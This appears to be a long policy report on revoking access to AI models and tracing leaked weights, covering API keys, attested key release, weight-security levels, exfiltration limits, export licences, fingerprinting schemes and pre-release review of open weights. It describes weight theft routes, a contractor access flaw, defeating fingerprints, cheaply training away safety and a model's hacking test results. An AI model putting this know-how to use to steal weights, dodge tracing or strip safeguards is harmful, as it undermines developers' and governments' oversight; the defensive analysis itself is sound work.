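
Revocation means withdrawing access that someone lawfully had. A developer can revoke access to a model only if the person keeps needing something from the developer. A hosted user needs the developer's computers for every answer, and a customer with an encrypted copy needs a key. Someone with a readable copy and enough chips needs nothing more, so an order to stop works only if they obey it. Revocation therefore depends on custody, meaning physical and technical control of the computers that store and run the weights. The developer has to settle who will have custody before it gives access, because it cannot regain custody of a copy afterwards.

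| Form of access | What stops | Who has to act | How fast | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or API key | The login or key | Developer | Seconds to minutes | Past answers and anything built from them |
| Model on a cloud partner's machines | The partner's service, or the key to its copy | Partner, or the developer if it alone holds the key | Minutes to hours | Past answers |
| Encrypted copy on the customer's machines | The supply of keys | Developer | When the current key runs out | An unreadable file |
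| Readable copy under contract | Updates and the right to use the model | Customer | Whenever the customer chooses | A working model |
| Published weights | The original download page | Everyone with a copy | Never, in practice | A working model |

A recall order from the European Commission, or a shutdown order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would work no faster than this.

### Accounts and API keys

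A customer's program usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. Once the developer cancels the key, its servers reject the next request. The developer also has to stop work already under way. If its system checks the key only at the start of a job, an AI agent partway through a task of several hours will finish it.

Cancelling a key closes one account, but the person behind it may have others. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. At an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, closing one would have made almost no difference. US security agencies described the method in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning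 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the companies buy access through proxy services called "transfer stations", which disguise the customer's country, and spread their requests over pools of paid accounts. China rejects the accusation. Closing an account also does not take back answers that a rival has already used for distillation.

A developer also can't withdraw access that it doesn't know about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic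 learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, so more than 99 per cent of Mythos Preview's exposure came before the company knew. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported in April that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic replied that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond a supplier's systems, according to The Next Web. The two accounts may describe the same incident, since both involve a contractor and the same model, but the details about the Discord group come from Bloomberg's reporting.

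Anthropic's August disclosure also reported that, for eleven months, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging of suspicious requests on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and its staff searched them and found no clearly concerning misuse. Without the transcripts, it could not have told which accounts, if any, to close.

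### Copies in other hands

A developer needs a cloud partner's cooperation to end access through that partner, unless the developer alone controls the decryption key. The partner may hold copies of the weights in several regions and in its backups. It may also sell access under its own accounts, in which case the developer may not know who the end users are. To cut off one of them, the developer would have to ask the partner to do it or withdraw the model from the partner's whole service.

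Nobody can prove that a customer has deleted a readable copy of the weights, so the developer's only remaining influence is the ability to withhold updates, technical help and the next model. That may persuade a bank to delete its copy, because the bank will want the next model, but it would have little effect on a spy agency.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its influence over who uses the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts open models with Claude, where Anthropic could ban accounts it caught misusing the model. Users of an open model can run it without being monitored and remove its safeguards. Cloud hosts could still refuse to run an open model, but people with their own chips would not need a cloud host.

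### How well developers guard their own copies

A developer also cannot withdraw access to weights stolen from its own machines. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal employees |
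| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's supporting software, while the most capable state would have more than 80 per cent. For attackers at the top level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

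The leading American laboratories are well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that in August the company acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. That fits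 the reported rating, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. OpenAI did not name a level in its reply but said it used multiple layers of protection.

These ratings describe weak defences, not known thefts. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in November that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from US companies, but gave no evidence. Google's threat analysts have reported that hackers increasingly target AI assets, including weights, which makes attempts likely but does not establish that any succeeded.

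Reaching SL3 looks feasible. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. In 2024, RAND said its most urgent measures would take about a year. More than two years later, the leading companies have not finished them, so money and priorities seem to matter more than technical difficulty. Security also slows research. Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access.

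RAND's priorities include keeping few copies of the weights and limiting how many people can access them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. Each laptop holding a copy is another device that someone could steal or break into. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of stealing the file, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63 per cent with 1,000 people and 5 per cent with 50. If copying the file also needs two people's approval, two of the 50 would have to be dishonest in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.1 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because a dishonest employee can recruit or deceive a colleague.

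Reducing the number of people with access to the weights does not necessarily reduce the number who know how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how, unlike weights, generally cannot be isolated as one digital file, and that some of it can be passed on in a short conversation.

### Limiting what can leave

Because a weights file is so large, a developer can slow its theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes 11.6 days to get out, and a file the size of Kimi K3's takes 18 days. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit around each "weight enclave", a sealed-off group of machines that holds the weights in a single building. The limit would hold even if a thief controlled the software inside. They would allow larger transfers only on encrypted physical media, such as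 a disk that a trusted person carries.

The limit only slows a theft, so someone has to notice it before the transfer ends. The contractors' route to Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks, longer than the 11.6 days it takes to transfer a terabyte under the limit.

A narrow connection can carry the text a model writes for a modest number of users. At about 200 bytes a second for each user, one megabyte a second serves 5,000 people at once. A million people would need 200 megabytes a second, which would let a thief take a terabyte in 83 minutes. A developer could split the service among 200 enclaves and limit each to one megabyte a second. A thief inside one enclave would then be held to the slower rate, but the developer would have 200 copies of the weights to guard.

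This is one reason the strictest security suits a model that a company uses only internally. The SL5 draft allows no connection to outside networks, so a developer that followed it could not sell the same copy of the model as a public service. The draft mainly addresses a laboratory whose AI does most of its research, where the model is worth more to the company in internal use than on sale.

### Releasing a key to a machine that proves itself

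A customer with an encrypted copy on its own machines decrypts it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the computer, including its administrator. The developer releases the key in these steps:

1. When the chip maker builds the chip, it puts a secret signing key inside and issues a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
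2. The customer starts the developer's program in the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the program and of the low-level software that controls the chip.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can unlock it.
4. The developer's key server sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
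5. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and the temporary public key. This is the attestation.
6. The server checks the signature, compares the hashes with its list of approved software, and looks up whether the customer still has permission.
7. If everything matches, the server locks the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it. The program unlocks it and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

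The customer's administrator sees only encrypted data throughout. If the customer alters the program to write the weights to a disk, the program's hash changes and the server refuses to release the key at step 6. A large model needs many chips, and each one has to pass the check and encrypt what it sends to the others.

An attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is free of mistakes, so the developer has to find any flaw that could leak the weights before adding the program to the approved list. Researchers have also broken hardware protections of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues write that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks, and that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor. An encrypted copy therefore suits a hospital or a bank much better than a data centre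 under a hostile government, which could spend months attacking a chip in a laboratory.

### Keys that expire

A decryption key does not expire on its own. To make access temporary, the developer writes the program to erase the key after a fixed time unless the developer's server renews it. The customer cannot remove that instruction without changing the program's hash. The program also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back, such as a counter inside the chip or a signed time from the developer's server. The program keeps the key only in protected memory, so it has to go through attestation again after a restart.

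With a seven-day key, the customer can use the model for at most seven days after the developer stops renewing the key. If the program renews the key before it runs out, a brief network fault during renewal does not stop the model.

| Key lasts | Program renews | Longest use after revocation | Break in renewals that the model is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
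| 1 day | Every hour | 1 day | 23 hours |
| 7 days | At expiry | 7 days | None |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days |

Reliability and control conflict here because the program cannot distinguish a network failure from a revocation. In both cases, it receives no renewal. A customer that can run the model for six days without the developer's server can also keep using it for at least six days after the developer wants it to stop.

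The developer can also send a message telling the program to erase its key immediately. A cooperative customer will let the message through, so the seven-day wait applies mostly to customers that deliberately disconnect their machines. That makes a fairly long lease reasonable for a hospital. The same lease would be too long for an order like the June 2026 letter, which gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. A developer that expects such orders would need one-hour keys for its most dangerous models and a very reliable key server. The server also needs strong protection, because a thief who copied its keys could read every customer's file, and anyone who shut it down could stop every customer's model.

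When the lease ends, the customer still has the encrypted file. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of some encryption, although US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes the fear that spies are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A customer could likewise keep the weights file and a recording of the message that carried its key, and decrypt them later. The danger is smaller for weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model that is several years old by the time anyone can decrypt it will probably be far behind free models. A developer can reduce the danger further by using the newer encryption methods that technology companies are now urging everyone to adopt.

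### Revoking an export licence

Export officials can withdraw a licence more easily than they can refuse one. An applicant has 20 days to answer a planned refusal, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the bureau can revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. The rules once tied this power to known violations, according to the bureau's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011), but the current text has no such condition.

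The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act against a person instead of a single licence. BIS explains that an order denying someone export privileges can suspend or revoke all of that person's licences and restrict their access to anything under US export law. Licence exceptions, which allow exports without a licence, can also be revoked under the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

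All these powers work best on deliveries that have not finished. If goods are already on a ship, BIS can order the carrier to unload them or bring them back. A terabyte of weights can arrive in under a quarter of an hour, and the revocation rule does not require anyone to return or destroy what has already arrived. The licence holder must keep its licence and shipping records, which help investigators, and the recipient still needs permission to send the item on to another country if it is still controlled. Officials would have to write any deletion requirement into the licence's conditions at the start. The exporter must pass those conditions on in writing, and the licence can also require it to obtain the recipient's written acknowledgement.

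The standard terms of a licence suit weights badly. Licences normally last four years, many times longer than a frontier model keeps its lead, and those for software and technology, unlike those for goods, have no limit on quantity. Officials should therefore set a shorter period and limit the number of copies. If BIS later drops the licence requirement, as it dropped the unused control on weights in November 2026, the licence conditions stop binding the recipient. A developer that wants the conditions to last should repeat them in its own contract.

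Revoking a licence has much more effect when it covers decryption keys that need renewing. If BIS revoked a licence for a customer with a seven-day key, the developer would comply by not sending the next key, and the customer would lose the model within a week without having to do anything.

### A checklist for withdrawal

| When | Step | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving access | Record who each customer is, who owns it and where its users are | The developer has to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did in June 2026 |
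| Before giving access | List every route to the model, including partners, resellers and contractors | A forgotten route stays open |
| Before giving access | Build and test separate switches for users, organisations, countries, models and risky features | The only switch turns off the whole model |
| Before giving access | Prepare a weaker model to take over | Customers' products fail at once |
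| Before giving access | Keep contacts for hospitals, utilities and other critical users, and agree how much warning they will get | They learn of the cut-off from an error message |
| During withdrawal | Cancel keys, stop running jobs, stop renewing leases and alert partners | People who are already logged in carry on |
| Afterwards | Try closed accounts on every route and search the logs for later requests | The developer only assumes that the cut-off worked |
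| Afterwards | Get written confirmation from partners, and tell officials which copies nobody can check | Officials may believe that readable copies have gone |

Identity records are the hardest item to prepare. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would create a serious privacy risk by collecting everyone's passport, and a thief could still use someone else's. The developer could instead reserve strict identity checks for its most dangerous models and make business customers responsible for knowing their own staff. The US agencies also recommend watching for suspicious behaviour, such as an account working around the clock without human pauses.

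The agencies suggest switching suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. This makes sense against a thief, who would respond to a closed account by opening another. It would be dangerous for a hospital, whose staff might unknowingly rely on worse answers, so the developer should tell legitimate customers about any switch. The developer should also be fairly sure of its suspicions, since an honest company that runs automated software all night can look much like a distiller.

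Advance warning carries a risk too. A week's notice that gives a hospital time to change systems also gives a dishonest customer time to collect answers. The developer can limit this risk by agreeing with officials beforehand on a short list of critical users, and by leaving only those users connected for a fixed time. The June letter did not allow such a period, but a future order could.

A developer can rehearse withdrawing access on test accounts before a real order arrives, and measure the time between the instruction to withdraw and the last request that gets through.

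## Tracing a leaked copy to its source

A developer cannot recall a readable copy of the weights once it has leaked, but may be able to trace its source. If a stranger's website starts selling access to a model that behaves very like the developer's own, the developer has to establish whether the model is a copy, which recipient's copy it is, and who passed it on. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

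| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a copy of ours? | A statistical comparison with the original | Which recipient had it |
| Whose copy was it? | A fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs for each recipient | Whether the recipient leaked it or a thief took it |
| Who passed it on? | Access logs, copying records, messages, payments and witnesses | Who else now has it |

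Researchers do not agree on what "fingerprint" and "watermark" mean. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses "fingerprint" for traits that a model has without anyone planting them, and many papers call any planted mark a "watermark".

### The Mistral leak

In late January 2024, almost 11 months after the LLaMA leak, an anonymous user posted a strong, unexplained language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the file as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. He commented on the post that its author "might consider attribution", but did not demand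 a takedown.

Mensch did not name the customer or say how Mistral traced the leak. The watermark may have identified the customer, but only a few selected customers had early access, so Mistral could also have asked each of them, or the employee may have admitted the leak. The case is therefore weak evidence that watermarks can trace a leak.

### Testing descent

Training starts from random numbers, and two developers who start separately get different ones. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model starts from its weights, and traces of them remain. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for those traces in the order of a network's units. The units in a layer could stand in any order without changing what the network computes, so their order is an accident of the random start. The test has three steps:

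1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other.
2. Check whether the pairs line up, with the first unit matching the first, the second matching the second, and so on. They mostly do if one model descends from the other. If the models are unrelated, the order is as random as a shuffled pack of cards.
3. Calculate how often a random shuffle would line up this well, and combine the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability of so close a match between models that started separately.

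The researchers compared 21 models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. When they compared Mistral's leaked model with Llama 2, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. A later Llama model of the same size gave 0.57, as expected for unrelated models. These results support Mensch's account of how Mistral built the model, but they link the file to Meta, not to Mistral or the customer.

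Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat the exact test. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that tolerates such changes, but it gives only an approximate p-value. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how each model transforms its input from layer to layer. It reports that this method still works after fine-tuning, compression and merging (combining the weights of several models).

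All these tests need the suspect's weights, which a thief running the model on a website is unlikely to hand over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only needs to query the suspect through an interface. The test sends the suspect and its supposed parent random prompts with no obvious continuation and counts how often their next tokens agree. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any of several unrelated control models.

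In trials with more than 600 models, the tracing methods found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants. Five to ten per cent of the models they flagged were not descendants, and that share would be higher in a search where real copies are rarer. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and the trials assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

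Leaving out the controls can lead to a false accusation. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyun, who runs the Korean company PsionicAI, said that Upstage, another Korean company, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model. His evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity in parts of the models' normalisation layers. Upstage replied that these layers look alike in almost any language model, and it opened its training records in a live broadcast the next day. Ko apologised on 3 January, according to Asiae's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

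A free tool Cisco released that spring also reads normalisation layers, but only as one of five signals from the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the tool first compares the two models' designs without opening the weights, and treats identical specifications as a sign of common origin. Many companies use the same building blocks, so a match at that stage is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the models are related.

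A developer can also use its training log to test whether a suspect model descends from its own. Models keep faint traces of the order in which they saw their training text, with stronger traces of later examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's behaviour follows that order. But if a developer has given the same model to 50 recipients, no test of descent can tell the copies apart, because they all come from one training run.

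### Marks written into the weights

To tell the copies apart, the developer has to make each one slightly different before delivery. Giving each of 50 recipients a unique code takes at least 6 bits, because 5 bits allow only 32 codes and 6 bits allow 64. With only 14 codes unused, one misread bit usually turns one recipient's code into another's. Correcting any single misread bit requires a code of at least 10 bits.

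Recipients who compare their copies are a bigger problem. Suppose recipient 3 has the code 000011 and recipient 5 has 000101. Their codes differ only in the fourth and fifth bits, so they could mix their copies to produce 000001 or 000111. Those codes belong to recipients 1 and 7, so the developer would accuse an innocent customer. The usual defence is a Tardos code, a longer code with random symbols, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos. A mixture of several Tardos codes still resembles the codes of the recipients who mixed them more than anyone else's.

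Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, apply such codes to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Their method works like this:

1. The developer plans a code with 16 positions and four possible symbols at each, and chooses a secret trigger phrase for each position.
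2. It trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol at each position. When the trigger for a position appears, the change makes the router pick a particular expert that it would rarely choose otherwise.
3. For each recipient it draws a random code and adds the 16 matching changes to the weights. This takes seconds and needs no further training.
4. To read the code in a suspect file, it enters the triggers and watches which experts the router picks. It can also subtract the original weights and calculate which of the 64 changes explain the difference.

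The researchers made 50 marked copies of each of five models, the largest with about 30 billion weights, and both ways of reading the marks recovered every symbol. They matched every copy to the right recipient, even with up to 10,000 recipients. Through an interface that returned only text, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full, using 128 prompts for each copy. The marked models kept on average 96.9 per cent of their accuracy on four standard tests, but one model's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent, so a developer would need to test marked copies before selling them.

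The researchers could still read at least 98 per cent of the symbols from the router's choices after further training, and at least 96.9 per cent when they stored the router's weights in four bits each. They also averaged the weights of several copies, as colluding recipients might. Among 100 recipients, the 16-position code identified every member of groups of up to 20. Among 10,000, it did so only for groups of up to five. A longer code did better. The researchers did not test groups that combine their copies in other ways.

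A file may also pass legitimately through several holders, for example from a developer to a cloud host to a customer. *LineageMark* (2026) lets each holder add a mark without erasing the earlier ones. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, four marks survived light fine-tuning and compression to eight bits, and more than 90 per cent of each survived compression to four bits. The marks would help investigators find the last honest holder, since a leaker has no reason to add one.

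### Secret prompts with planted replies

A developer can plant unusual replies to secret prompts in its model so that it can later test a suspected copy just by querying it. It trains the model to answer each prompt sensibly but in a way few other models would, such as recommending gaiters for a wet walk where most would suggest a raincoat. To run the test, it sends the prompts to the suspect model and counts the planted replies.

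In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with little loss of quality. Earlier designs with natural-looking prompts noticeably harmed the model after 256 pairs. When the researchers trained the model further on ordinary instructions, 77 per cent of 1,024 planted replies survived, as did more than 60 per cent of 8,192.

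A developer needs many prompts because each test reveals the prompts it uses to the suspect, who can then block them. If every prompt works only once and each test uses ten, 24,576 prompts are enough for about 2,450 tests.

To identify the recipient, the developer gives each copy its own random selection of the prompts and looks for the copy whose selection best fits the suspect's replies. In simulations with 2,048 copies and about 500 prompts in each, Nasery and colleagues almost always identified at least one of three hosts who had pooled their copies. The number of prompts that guarantees success rises steeply with group size, by about 25 times from three members to four. But each extra member means running another model for every answer, so large groups would be expensive.

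These results mostly concern ordinary changes to a model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a hostile host could defeat almost all of ten published schemes, including the one just described, while keeping the model useful. Newer designs no longer depend on exact replies to single prompts. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a signature over many ordinary-looking replies, which reveal the owner only when taken together. This makes the signature less fragile, but a scheme that survives fine-tuning and compression may still fail against a deliberate attack.

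### How many false matches to expect

Suppose each of 50 recipients has ten different secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives any one planted reply by chance 1 per cent of the time. The probability that it gives at least five of a recipient's ten planted replies is then about 2.4 in 100 million. If the developer checks 10,000 models against all 50 recipients, it makes 500,000 comparisons and should expect about 0.012 false matches.

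A stricter threshold also misses more real copies. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 60 per cent chance that each planted reply survives later changes to the model.

| Hits needed out of 10 | Expected false matches in 500,000 comparisons | Chance of catching a real copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 99% |
| 4 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.012 | 83% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 63% |

Using more prompts increases the share of real copies caught and reduces false matches. With 20 prompts and a threshold of seven hits, the developer would catch 99 per cent of real copies and expect about 0.0003 false matches.

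This arithmetic assumes that one accidental hit does not make another more likely. But unrelated models may learn from the same public text and answer natural questions identically, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns. In the extreme case, where a model gives either all ten planted replies or none, the chance of a false match is 1 per cent and the developer should expect 5,000 of them.

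The 1 per cent is also a guess. In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, the unmarked model gave the planted replies with an average probability of 1.4 per cent, which raises the expected number of false matches from 0.012 to 0.064. Their design guarantees only that no unrelated model will give a planted reply more than a third of the time. At that rate, an innocent model would pass the ten-prompt test 21 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, the chance of a false match with 77 hits from 100 prompts would be below one in a million billion, provided the hits are independent. A developer should therefore use far more than ten prompts before accusing anyone, and first try them on models that are certainly unrelated.

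### Models trained on another model's answers

A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so Zhu and colleagues' tests count it as independent. Tracing it means finding out whether someone trained it on the original's answers, and the suspects are account holders rather than recipients of the weights file. Distillation may also remove a mark in the weights that identifies a recipient. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) describes surviving distillation as a key challenge, although *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that its planted patterns of meaning remained detectable in distilled models.

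Some tests look for distillation directly. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two sets of small models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and one only on reference answers, to see how well distilled and independent models predict that reasoning. They then compare the suspect's score with those of the two sets. With a teacher of 7 billion weights and suspects of 3 billion, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, 2 per cent of independent models would be wrongly flagged, which is tolerable for a single suspect, but a search through 10,000 independent models would produce about 200 false alarms.

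*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) relies on the related fact that a model assigns higher probability to text from its own training than to other text. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) points out that tests that compare only behaviour can give wrong results when models have similar training data. It looks instead at which experts a model's router tends to choose, a pattern that distillation passes on. If a model has no experts, or the tester can only query it, the method first trains a stand-in with experts to imitate it.

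Even a reliable test would not show how the laboratory got the answers. The laboratory might have opened thousands of false accounts or collected answers that users had posted on the web. The developer would have to search its own logs for accounts that received the same answers, and those answers may have been spread across many customers.

### What a match is worth

Even when a false match is very unlikely, the accused may be innocent, because the chance of innocence also depends on how likely it was that the models tested included a leaked copy. In the ten-prompt test with a threshold of five hits, a match is right about 99 per cent of the time if exactly one of the 10,000 models is a leaked copy, but only about 41 per cent of the time if there is a 1 per cent chance that any leaked copy is among them. The developer can easily settle the doubt by sending the matching model a fresh set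 of prompts from the same recipient's list.

The best evidence comes from the weights, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer could get them through a court order. A match found through the interface could help persuade a judge to grant the order. The accused can answer with training records, as Upstage did.

A court should also consider that the developer may be lying. Anyone who has the weights can measure a model's natural traits and claim to be its owner, which is why *iSeal* (2025) plants a mark made with a private key. Even with a secret mark, a dishonest developer can choose prompts that independent models also answer in the required way. *FIT-Print* (2025) showed that false claims of this kind worked against three published methods. Registering the prompts early does not help if the developer chose them for this purpose, so a court should have its own expert try the prompts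 on several unrelated models.

A recipient accused of a leak, such as a bank, could also argue that the copy came from the developer's own staff, because the developer can make a file with any recipient's mark. The developer should deposit its list of codes with a neutral third party before the first delivery, so that it can't choose a culprit afterwards. It would also need logs showing who could reach the bank's version on the developer's own machines.

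The contract determines what the developer has to prove. If the licence makes a bank responsible for any leak of its copy, whatever the cause, a solid match to the bank's copy and the delivery record could be nearly enough. If the bank is liable only for carelessness or dishonesty, the developer needs evidence of how the file got out. A prosecutor who wants to charge one of the ten employees with access needs the logs, because all ten used the same marked file.

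### Known recipients and thieves

A fingerprint can make a bribe much less attractive. In the earlier example, a company was offered $10 million for a copy and risked a $252 million penalty, so the deal was profitable at a 2 per cent chance of discovery. If a fingerprint raised that chance to 50 per cent, the expected penalty would be $126 million, and the developer would also know which company to refuse its next model. The LLaMA leaker might also have hesitated if every approved researcher had known that their copy could be traced to them.

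Tracing works only if the leaked copy surfaces. A buyer that runs the model privately gives the developer nothing to test, so tracing hardly changes the seller's risk. A foreign intelligence service would probably run it privately too, and location checks on its chips would not reveal which model they were running.

A thief who breaks into the developer's own systems may take the unmarked original, which points to no recipient. The developer can also mark its internal copies, and 8 bits would be enough to distinguish 200 groups of machines. The mark would show which group the file came from, so investigators would know which logs to read first, but it would not identify the thief. A thief who steals from a customer has a further advantage, because the mark in the stolen file points to the customer.

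## Reviewing a model before its weights are published

A fingerprint can point to a leaker because each recipient's copy is different. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone downloads the same file and has permission to hold it, so there is no leaker to find. The developer also cannot revoke access to a copy once someone has downloaded it. Any objection therefore has to come before the developer posts the file, because closing the download page later does not remove the copies people already have.

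A mistaken objection is easier to correct, because the authority can lift it at any time and the developer can then publish the same weights.

### What reviewers should test

Reviewers learn little from a model's refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can train them away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safety training removed are already on Hugging Face. Reviewers should therefore do what an attacker would do, which is to remove the refusals, train the model further on the dangerous skill, and give it tools. They should also record how much time and money this takes.

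OpenAI did something close to this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. It delayed the release for more safety testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and published it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

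The comparison with existing models matters because an attacker gains nothing from a new model if an equally capable one is already free to download. But OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models as well as open ones, and a closed model is a poor baseline because its provider can refuse requests and ban accounts. A fairer test would give the new model and the best open one the same hostile fine-tuning, then compare them.

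Even that baseline rises with every release, so small steps can add up to a large one even if no single step looks reckless. To guard against this, reviewers can also set a fixed capability limit, such as the ability to take over a well-defended network unaided.

The review should also count what people would lose if the developer kept the weights back. Researchers rely heavily on open models, which made up 59.3 per cent of model uses in scientific papers that worked with several model families, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Defenders sometimes need a model that runs on their own machines, as Hugging Face's staff did in July 2026. Running a model locally can also be cheaper. One user quoted in *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a forum for people who run models at home, calculated that processing eight billion tokens took $20 of electricity, compared with $400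 through the cheapest hosted service.

Some of the benefit and some of the danger of open models come from users being able to escape safety filters. Members of that forum also chose open models for this reason, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Most of them probably want nothing worse than a less preachy assistant, but people with worse aims can use the same weights.

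Reviewers should count only the benefits and harms that the new model adds to those of models already available. A biologist who can already download a slightly weaker model loses little by waiting for the new one.

### A week with Kimi K3

The closest thing so far to a government review before publication was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot opened hosted access to it on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking skills and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Before K3, GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model with the strongest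 hacking skills.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting the 41 flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result suggests a danger to small, badly protected companies more than to banks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

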